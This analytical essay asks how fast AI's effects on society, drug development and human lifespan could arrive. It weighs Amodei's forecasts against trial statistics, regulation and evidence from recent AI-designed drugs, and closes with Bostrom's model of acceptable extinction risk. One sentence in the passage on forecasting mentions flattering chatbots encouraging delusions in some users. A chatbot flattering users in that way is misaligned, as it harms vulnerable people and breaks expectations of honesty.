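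In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also find that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made those parts efficient. This is the weak-links argument applied to a single workplace. They add that competitors in law and science may use the time they save to outdo each other, with little gain to society.

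They think most of this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself.

Some argue that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, and that most people used AI so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They grant that companies can now give a new model to everyone at once, while households once had to save up for a computer, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Their figures describe how people used chatbots in 2024 and 2025, so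 they can't show how quickly employers would adopt an AI that does an entire job.

The stronger reply is that such an AI could handle much of its own adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, while earlier technologies forced companies to reorganise jobs around them. A company does not redesign its offices before hiring an experienced accountant, and it might not need to for an AI that can read old files and ask colleagues questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what the AI needs to know is not written down. But once one copy has learned it, every other copy could have it too. Slow companies might also lose customers to new ones that use AI from the start.

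*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start would not make AI a continuation of past technologies, because its effects could speed up later.

These replies are strongest where AI takes over existing work inside a company, and weaker where the delay comes from outside it. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are enormous and well known. Even if an AI learned a controller's job in a day, the same bodies would still have to approve the new system. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about aviation and hospitals but wrong about bookkeeping, in which case the effects would arrive further apart in time than either side expects.

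### The order that follows

Ranked by lag alone, purely digital effects come first. Effects that need permission, experiments or new physical capital come later.

| What the effect has to wait for | Examples | What sets the shortest possible lag |
|---|---|---|
| Little except computers and a willing user | Software, translation, advice, automated office work | How soon people or companies decide to use it |
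| Permission | Self-driving cars, AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor | Lawmakers, regulators and courts |
| Experiments | New drugs, new materials | The longest chain of tests that depend on each other |
| New physical capital | Homes, power stations, household robots | Construction time and the output of factories |

The three slower groups have no fixed order. A government can grant permission in a week or refuse it for fifty years, though attackers don't wait for it. Experiments and construction take a minimum amount of time even when everybody is in a hurry. Some effects belong to more than one group. A drug needs experiments and then permission, and cheap housing needs permits as well as builders.

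AI also tends to gain an ability earlier when its effects follow quickly, which reinforces this ranking. AlphaZero improved quickly because it could practise entirely inside a computer, and a product that needs nothing outside a computer also reaches users quickly. A household robot takes longer to develop and longer to reach users, because it has to learn in the physical world and then a factory has to build it.

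The ranking is less useful for predicting which digital effects will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in 2021 Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the following years remarkably well, but that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage in some users, surprised most observers. Both needed only a computer and a willing user, so they would have come early in the ranking if anyone had thought to include them.

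## How soon could new medicines reach patients?

A new drug requires experiments and then regulatory approval, so new medicines would be among the slower effects of AI. How long they would take depends on which parts of that process AI can shorten.

### From target to approved drug

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that this usually takes three to five years. After safety tests in animals, the drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Then a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether the company may sell it.

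AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's figures for each phase. The genomics scientist Teslo gives a much higher success rate for phase 3 in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

| Stage | Who takes part, and what it tests | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people; safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients; signs that it works, side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
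| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients; whether it beats the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% (FDA), 57.8% (Teslo) |

With the FDA's phase 3 figure, about 6 percent of the drugs that enter trials would reach the regulator's decision, compared with about 13 percent with Teslo's. Teslo's figure fits better with the usual estimates of overall success. Teslo says about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* says regulators approve about 12 percent and that this share has changed little in decades.

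Even the longest times in the table add up to less than seven years, but IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. It attributes this to slow patient recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials.

Adding up the time each step takes shows how much time faster research would save. This example assumes four years to find the target and molecule, and ten years for trials and approval. It leaves out the animal safety tests in between.

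| Illustration | Target and molecule (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| AI cuts the early work to 18 months | 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| AI makes the early work 100 times faster | 0.04 | 10 | 10.04 |
| The same, and trials and approval take half as long | 0.04 | 5 | 5.04 |
| The same, but trials and approval take one year | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |

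If clinical trials stay as they are, even instant drug discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times faster, so the debate about how soon AI could bring new medicines is mostly about trials.

Teslo warns against confusing the speed of a trial with its chance of success. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but each drug would still take ten years. The success rate can affect timing, though, when researchers test one idea after another. They would need an average of two attempts to find a drug that works, instead of ten. A disease for which every drug has failed so far might then get its first treatment decades earlier, even if no trial ran faster.

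### The compressed 21st century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He envisions an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments. He thinks sceptics underestimate AI because they imagine a tool that only analyses existing data.

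His argument starts from the claim that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. They are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and the mRNA technique behind some COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He gives several reasons for thinking that more intelligence would help. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR is based on, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. And many successful projects were small, or began as afterthoughts, so a lack of money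 had not held them back.

He doubts that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one year, even with many independent discoveries under way at once, because animal experiments and new laboratory equipment would have to work the first time.

He expects, among other things, prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic diseases and prevention of Alzheimer's. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, partly because they have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in a hundred years and take about 148 years to fall by 95 percent.

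The weaker part of the argument is the step from discovery to treatment. CRISPR and mRNA were methods, and patients benefited only after researchers had turned them into products and tested them on people. If trials and approval still take ten years, a drug that AI designs in the second year after powerful AI arrives will reach patients in the twelfth, after the period Amodei's forecast covers. If they take one year, researchers will have time to develop several generations of drugs, each better than the last. Amodei assumes about one year because he expects the new drugs to work much better than today's.

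### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm.

Statistics supports him on the size of trials. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, a dummy treatment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect by the usual standard, each group needs roughly

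n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

patients, where Δ is the average benefit and σ is how much patients vary (their standard deviation). If the benefit is a tenth of σ, each group needs 1,600 patients. If it is half of σ, 64 are enough. Doubling the benefit cuts the trial to a quarter of its size, and smaller trials recruit their patients sooner.

Side effects are no easier to find when a drug works well. Researchers need to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. If the side effect appears only after two years of use, they also have to wait two years.

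Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months to win approval. He thinks two months would have been enough. The process was fast partly because the vaccines worked very well, but also because scientists had already studied mRNA and related coronaviruses for years. Companies also overlapped trial phases that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In December 2020 American regulators granted only an emergency authorisation, and they fully approved the first vaccine in August 2021.

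COVID-19 was also easier to study than most diseases, because it was spreading so widely that a vaccine trial could produce results within months. About 43,000 people took part in the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and 170 of them had caught COVID-19 by the final analysis, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. If the same vaccine had been tested when infections were a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to collect the same number of cases.

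In a reply to Teslo published by Asimov Press, a reader goes further than Amodei, arguing that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a miracle drug, nobody would need fifteen years of studies to see that it worked. This is right about the benefit of a drug that cures sick people, but it applies much less to prevention. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's would have no visible effect on healthy 60-year-olds for years, however well it worked, unless some earlier measurement reliably predicted the disease.

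### What AI would still have to learn from patients

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that AI lacks the data to design cancer drugs reliably. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from a large, orderly collection of measured shapes, and scientists could check its predictions. Cancer is more than 200 different diseases, and no such collection exists for it. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Many older records are incomplete or hard to use. Superintelligence could design better experiments, but someone would still have to run them.

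This argument is strongest for diseases that involve several organs or develop over decades. Some genetic diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis, come from a single molecular fault, so AI has much less to discover before it can propose a treatment.

Existing data may also contain findings that people have missed. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a Stanford project in which AI agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. Drugs were 48 percent more likely to reach the market if their targets were concentrated in particular types of cell and the targets' genes behaved like an on-off switch. But this pattern comes from past trials, and the researchers still have to show that choosing targets this way leads to better drugs.

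Teslo thinks the missing data will have to come from many more small, early trials in people. AI needs the results of such trials to predict which drugs will work, so its predictions can improve only as fast as results come in.

Even very good predictions of which drugs will work might not make late-stage trials faster. Experiments on rats already predict well which drugs will help osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and about 84 percent of phase 3 trials for it succeed. But fractures are rare, so the trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. If AI made drugs for other slow diseases equally predictable, companies might still prefer to work on diseases with shorter trials.

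Trials can get answers sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI might find many more of these. But Teslo describes a twelve-year effort to have bone density accepted, and says the main obstacles were scattered data, too little funding and a slow approval process.

### How have drugs designed with AI done so far?

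The best-documented example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate, and that 78 healthy people then took part in a phase 1 trial. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry itself.

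The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, had 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned the patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine reported that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients.

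The trial had only about 18 people in each group. By the formula above, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a benefit almost as large as the standard deviation between patients. Most patients who stopped treatment because of side effects had liver problems or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators asked for longer and larger trials with patients from around the world.

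The first patient in the phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026, fifteen months after the phase 2a results appeared in a journal. That gap was almost as long as the search for the target and the molecule. The trial is expected to enrol about 320 patients and will again compare the drug with a placebo, over 52 weeks of treatment. Its lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. The trial's registry entry lists the main results for October 2029, so approval looks more likely in 2030 than in 2029.

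Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA expects to decide on approval in early 2027. But it is debatable whether AI discovered the drug. Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

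Zasocitinib is nevertheless a good test of Amodei's argument about large effects. A difference this large would show up in a trial with around ten patients in each group, and it appears within four months. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even with such a large effect, the drug will have taken six or seven years to reach a decision, far longer than one year.

Recruitment is the bottleneck for GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that its maker, Generate Biomedicines, optimised with AI. Two phase 3 trials of 786 people each are under way. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, but the company does not expect to finish enrolling patients until the first half of 2028.

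Other drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). By autumn 2026, no drug that AI had clearly discovered had full FDA approval.

Success rates across many drugs are somewhat more informative. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-assisted drugs with other drugs from companies of the same size. Of the AI-assisted drugs, 75 percent passed phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for the others, but they did no better in phase 2. Too few had completed phase 3 to compare. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more favourable phase 2 success rate, 45 percent against 29 percent for the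 whole industry. Part of that gap may reflect differences between small AI companies and the rest of the industry, so Roland's comparison is the better guide.

If AI mostly improves molecules, one would expect an advantage in phase 1 but not in phase 2. The developers of most of the drugs in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. A better molecule may be safer and easier to dose, which helps in phase 1, but it doesn't help in phase 2 if the target has little to do with the disease.

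So far AI has shortened only the stages before clinical trials, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the companies themselves. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives the total length of the clinical stages as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Most drugs that finished in 2025 entered trials long before today's AI existed, so these figures don't show that AI can't help.

AI might help sooner by warning companies which trials are likely to fail. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials with virtual patients. It gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials in advance, and five of the first six were correct. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about one time in nine, so it is too early to rely on the method.

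### Could regulators make trials faster?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and that without reform AI would overload that process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests or dosing studies. He would also let trials replace some patients on placebo with a simulated comparison group.

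Teslo wants more early trials in people, while Amodei wants lighter requirements for trials. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that sites there can start giving patients a drug in about half the time it takes in the United States. Adopting this system would let the first trials start sooner but would not shorten phase 3.

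Regulators have started to make changes. In 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart introduced ten guiding principles for AI in drug development. Delaney, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes an FDA proposal to test AI tools in early trials. In the autumn, American health officials announced measures to speed up trials, and one official said these measures could allow the use of predictive AI.

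None of this has yet replaced evidence from patients. Late in 2026 the FDA rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its phase 3 trial had not shown that patients lived longer. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* also reports that an FDA programme for very fast reviews may be ending. Faster reviews would save little time, because the decision on zasocitinib should take only about half a year. Even an instant decision would leave more than nine of the ten years.

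Simulations can replace a trial only if they predict what happens to people. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should check models against real patients' outcomes and should still require a randomised trial where nothing else can settle the question. Checking the models will take years of ordinary trials.

### Which patients would benefit first?

The earliest medical benefit might come from drugs that already exist. Doctors already know an approved drug's common side effects, and factories already make it. If AI discovers that the drug also treats another disease, doctors in many countries could prescribe it for that disease before the regulator approves the new use. Some benefit could then arrive within months, though only for diseases that an existing drug treats.

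The first new drugs would probably treat diseases where patients visibly improve within weeks, such as psoriasis or an infection. Drugs that prevent slow diseases would come much later. Investors already favour drugs that can be tested quickly. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints, which give quicker answers, for blood cancers, but does so about half the time for solid tumours.

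Manufacturing delays some treatments more than others. A factory can make millions of identical pills, but a therapy that reprograms a patient's own immune cells has to be made separately for each person. Amodei hopes AI will make personalized cancer treatments affordable, since much of their cost today is expert time.

Approval in one country doesn't bring a drug to everyone. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, but only 53 in the United States, and 30 were available only in China. Amodei points out that medicines, unlike many other technologies, usually do come into use once they exist, but patients in poorer countries could wait longer after the first approval than all the trials took.

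## Could longer lives be one of the first effects?

Slowing or reversing ageing is a different task from curing diseases one at a time. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If doctors halved the risk of death from every cause at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk that a 62-year-old faces today, and people would live almost eight years longer. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut the risk about 660-fold. A treatment for ageing itself would slow the rise in risk or reverse it.

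Nobody has shown that any treatment lengthens people's lives by slowing aging. If AI designed one early in a takeoff, doctors and patients would still need to find out whether it worked.

### Why ageing is hard to test

How long that takes depends on whether the treatment reverses ageing or only slows it. A drug that made old bodies eight years younger within months would halve patients' risk of death almost at once. If a drug instead halved the speed of ageing, patients' bodies after a year would be six months younger than they would have been without it, and their risk of death would be only 4 percent lower. Halving the risk would take sixteen years.

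A trial has to record about 65 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved risk of death at the usual standard of statistical significance. Suppose 1,000 people in their mid-seventies take part, half of them on placebo, and 3 percent of the placebo group die in the first year. A trial of the drug that reverses ageing would then take about two and a half years. With 1,000 people aged 50, it would take almost thirteen years. A trial of the drug that slows ageing would take much longer at either age, because at first there would be hardly any difference in death rates between the drug and placebo groups.

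Neither trial could show that people now live to 150. Amodei concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without anyone being sure of it by then.

Regulators have not accepted a surrogate endpoint for ageing that would shorten trials. They also do not generally treat ageing as a disease, so a company has to name another condition that its drug treats.

Safety is also a bigger problem for anti-aging drugs than for most others. Someone with advanced cancer may accept a drug that kills one patient in a thousand. If 100 million healthy people took the same drug to stay young, it would kill 100,000 of them. Some harms, such as cancer, might not appear for years.

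### The case for early arrival

Amodei nevertheless lists a doubled lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things powerful AI might achieve in five to ten years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend" if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. He also notes that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. At Davos he made the claim more conditional, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He said that if you believe people could double the lifespan in 100 years without AI, then a doubling is "not at all crazy", and AI might bring it about in five to ten years.

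He guesses that the most important requirement is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement of how far a person's body has aged. Researchers could then learn within months whether a drug works, and improve it many times in a decade. But the biomarker has to stay reliable when people deliberately try to change it. Grey hair, for example, is a sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone younger. Similarly, an AI that searches millions of molecules for one that improves a biomarker may find one that has no effect on ageing itself.

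Demand for longer lives would be strong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people that ill value their time so highly, many would pay a great deal for extra years in a younger body, and older people own much of the world's wealth. Amodei expects longer healthy lives to ease the cost of pensions and health care, which would give governments a reason to pay too.

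People might not wait for ordinary approval. Amodei suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In 2025 Montana passed a law that allows licensed clinics to sell treatments that have completed only phase 1 trials. Patients could fly to such a place within days of its opening. But paying customers rarely agree to a placebo, so clinics like these may treat many people without learning much about whether the treatment works.

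Life extension would also need little new heavy industry, since the treatment might be a pill or a single injection. Manufacturers produced billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, the first full year of vaccination.

### Longevity escape velocity

The first treatments would not need to be very good, because a patient only has to survive until better ones arrive. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which new treatments add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year, so the people who receive them have more time left each year even as they age.

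In a hypothetical example, three people have 6, 15 and 30 years of life expectancy left. Medical progress adds 0.2 years to each person's remaining life expectancy every year, but a year also passes, so the total falls by 0.8 years annually. A breakthrough then raises the yearly gain to 1.2 years, and remaining life expectancy starts rising by 0.2 years annually for everyone still alive.

| Years left today (illustration) | If the breakthrough comes after 10 years | If the breakthrough comes after 20 years |
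|---|---|---|
| 6 (mid-eighties) | Dies in year 8 | Dies in year 8 |
| 15 (about 70) | Alive, with 7 years left | Dies in year 19 |
| 30 (about 50) | Alive, with 22 years left | Alive, with 14 years left |

The 70-year-old dies just over a year before the later breakthrough. An early drug that added only three years to their life would keep them alive until then, and so might end up adding decades. This makes modest treatments much more valuable to people who expect a fast takeoff than to people who don't.

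The table assumes that everyone lives as long as the average person their age, but some people in their mid-eighties will live another ten years, and some 50-year-olds will die next month. Escape velocity also requires continued gains. If a treatment adds twenty years, another advance must follow before those years run out, and each new treatment has to deal with whatever the last one left untreated.

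In the twentieth century, life expectancy at birth rose by about 0.35 years per year. Doubling it to 150 within ten years, as Amodei envisions, would require a rise of 7.5 years per year, more than twenty times as fast. He thinks a lifespan of 150 might provide enough time for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

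People could also pass longevity escape velocity without noticing. Whether they have passed it depends on treatments that do not exist yet. Official life expectancy figures are based on recent deaths, so they don't account for those treatments. People would also feel no different unless treatments restored their strength, memory or sight.

### Did the twentieth century extend lives or prevent early deaths?

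The trend behind Amodei's guess is weak evidence about ageing, because most of the gain came from preventing early deaths. If half of all people die at 5 and the other half at 75, average life expectancy is 40. If medicine then saves all the children, the average rises to 75, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Medicine can make that gain only once. Amodei's own figures for life expectancy are also 40 and 75. The longest documented life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

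The size of the next step also depends on how one continues the trend. Life expectancy rose by 35 years, almost doubling. Another 35 years would bring it to 110, while another doubling would bring it to 150.

*Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, suggests that humans, as the longest-lived primates, might be close to their natural limit. In its model of ageing, the sources of damage multiply with age until the body can no longer remove the damage fast enough. To raise the maximum lifespan, a treatment would have to slow the build-up of these sources or speed up the removal of damage.

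Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing child deaths, but he argues that long trends usually consist of very different advances and that science would probably find a way to continue the rise in life expectancy. That is a weak reason to expect lifespans to double, since a trend can end when its main cause is used up.

A better reply is that evolution has lowered the rate at which sources of damage build up by seven orders of magnitude between yeast and humans, according to the Weizmann chapter. The rate is therefore not fixed in living things, and the rat experiments show that drugs can change lifespan within a single generation. But evolution had more than a billion years, so the comparison doesn't show whether medicine could do something similar in ten years.

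### Can AI learn fast enough from human bodies?

In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI cannot learn about ageing the way it learned about language. AI companies could train their models on billions of examples of writing, art and music. There is no comparable collection of data on what happens inside human bodies of different ages, and privacy laws would make one hard to assemble. Miller guesses that scientists have perhaps 0.01 percent of the data they would need.

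Miller also points out that chatbot developers get feedback quickly, because people rate the answers and the company uses millions of these ratings to improve the model. Finding out whether a longevity drug works in people takes years or decades, and the drug may have thousands of possible side effects. He says that even a very clever AI could not speed up this wait. He thinks the money now going into superintelligence would solve ageing sooner if people spent it directly on longevity research.

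A commenter suggests several ways to speed up testing. AI could test treatments on short-lived animals such as the worm C. elegans, and could run trillions of tiny experiments on human tissue. Genetically altered zebrafish get cancer within two to four weeks, so researchers could quickly test cancer treatments on them. Researchers could also try repairs on the bodies that more than 20,000 people donate to science each year. People close to death might accept treatments that a healthy person would refuse, and could travel into international waters if their own country banned those treatments.

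Testing treatments on short-lived animals is the strongest of these suggestions. A worm lives about three weeks, so researchers could run about seventeen rounds of treatments in a year, with enormous numbers of variants in each. But scientists have had fast feedback from worms and mice for decades, and have extended the lives of both without producing a proven longevity drug for people. AI would have to work out which animal results carry over to humans, and its conclusions would still have to be tested in people.

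The commenter also proposes simulating a body from its atoms up. Miller thinks this is infeasible because biological processes range from molecular reactions that take a tiny fraction of a second to diseases that take decades. FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* says consumers cannot yet get a validated digital twin, a computer model that reliably predicts how one person's body will age or respond to a drug.

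Miller's objection is strong against a drug that slows ageing in healthy 40-year-olds, but much weaker against one that reverses damage in old people, because doctors can tell within months whether a patient has regained the ability to see or walk. So if powerful AI extends lives early, it will probably begin by restoring lost abilities in old people, one organ at a time. The commenter also proposed cell-repairing nanobots, and Miller expects that the first several thousand patients to receive them would die gruesomely. A less drastic treatment in a single organ would put fewer people at risk.

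### What have trials found so far?

A treatment of this kind reached its first patient in June 2026 (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The trial tests cellular reprogramming, a way of making old cells behave like young ones. Four proteins called the Yamanaka factors can turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. That would be dangerous inside a patient, because a nerve cell that loses its specialized identity stops working and may become cancerous. Partial reprogramming is meant to stop before the cell loses that identity.

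The treatment, ER-100, comes from the company Life Biosciences. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, a disabled virus carries genes for three of the four factors into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The company left out the fourth because of its link to cancer. About 18 people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve are to take part.

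According to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026), each patient gets one injection in one eye, then takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch on the new genes. Doctors will check the treatment's safety and the patients' sight over the following months. Earlier animal studies suggested the method could repair damaged optic nerves and restore some vision. Life Biosciences chose the eye partly because it is fairly isolated from the rest of the body, so side effects should stay local.

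The trial could show fairly soon whether reprogramming makes old human cells work better, but it is too small to reveal rare harms. Success would not show that the method extends life, since hardly anyone dies of glaucoma. To extend life, doctors would have to reprogram cells in the heart, brain and blood vessels, where a cancer or a cell that lost its identity could kill the patient.

Trials in dogs can measure lifespan itself within a few years. The company Loyal enrolled about 1,300 older dogs in a placebo-controlled trial of LOY-002, a daily pill meant to extend healthy life. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary branch accepted that the drug had a reasonable expectation of effectiveness. This is one of the requirements for conditional approval, which would let Loyal sell the pill while it completes the trial. A separate trial, TRIAD, is designed to give 580 dogs rapamycin or a placebo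 for a year and then follow them for two more. Rapamycin suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of mice. A positive result in either trial would be important evidence from a large animal that lives with people, but it would not show what the drug does in humans.

The best-known proposal for testing a drug against ageing in people is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug with a long safety record. The researchers want to give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, and measure how soon they develop heart disease, cancer or dementia, or die. Success would give regulators a model for approving drugs against ageing as a whole. But metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would make much money from it. In 2025, about ten years after proposing the trial, the researchers still lacked the funds to start. AI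 would not have removed that obstacle, since the drug already existed and the trial design was ready.

Progress on biomarkers has been mixed. An ageing clock is a formula that estimates a person's biological age, usually from chemical marks on DNA that change over the years. Researchers can test how well a clock predicts death without waiting, by applying it to blood that people gave decades ago. Several clocks do predict who will die sooner, but to rely on one in a drug trial, researchers also need evidence that people live longer when a drug slows the clock.

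In CALERIE, an American trial, researchers asked 143 of 220 healthy adults to eat 25 percent less for two years, and they managed about 12 percent. Their ageing slowed by 2 to 3 percent according to DunedinPACE, a clock that measures the speed of ageing, but two other well-known clocks showed no clear effect. A 2025 analysis covered 777 people aged 70 or older from a Swiss trial. Those who took omega-3, a fatty acid in fish oil, for three years aged about three to four months less than the others by several clocks, but nobody knows whether they will live longer.

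Trusting such measurements too early can harm patients. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict death. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo, in the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

### Why the order matters for how fast to build superintelligence

If superintelligence would end ageing, every year without it means more deaths from ageing. Bostrom builds a model on this idea, considering only the interests of people alive today. He asks whether they would live longer on average if superintelligence were launched immediately than if it were never launched.

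Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has another 40 years to live, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. With it, he assumes rejuvenation would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

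Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it left ageing itself untreated, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

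Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97 percent risk. In his other models, they can wait while researchers make AI safer, though about one person in forty dies each year they wait. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic timing model is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent and more than nine years when it is 50 percent.

His basic model assumes that rejuvenation arrives with superintelligence. But if treatments need long trials, people will keep dying at today's rate for years after a successful launch. The next table adds this delay to his model. The last column also assumes that people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, one of the discount rates he uses elsewhere.

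| Lag between superintelligence and rejuvenation (illustration) | Highest acceptable risk, all years valued equally | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 10 years | 96% | 31% |
| 20 years | 95% | 21% |

Without a discount, the lag hardly matters, because 1,400 years of life outweigh almost anything that happens beforehand, but with a discount, a twenty-year lag cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. Old people lose the most from a lag. For example, if an 80-year-old has nine years left on average and a 2 percent chance of living another twenty, their highest acceptable risk with a twenty-year lag and no discount is about 76 percent.

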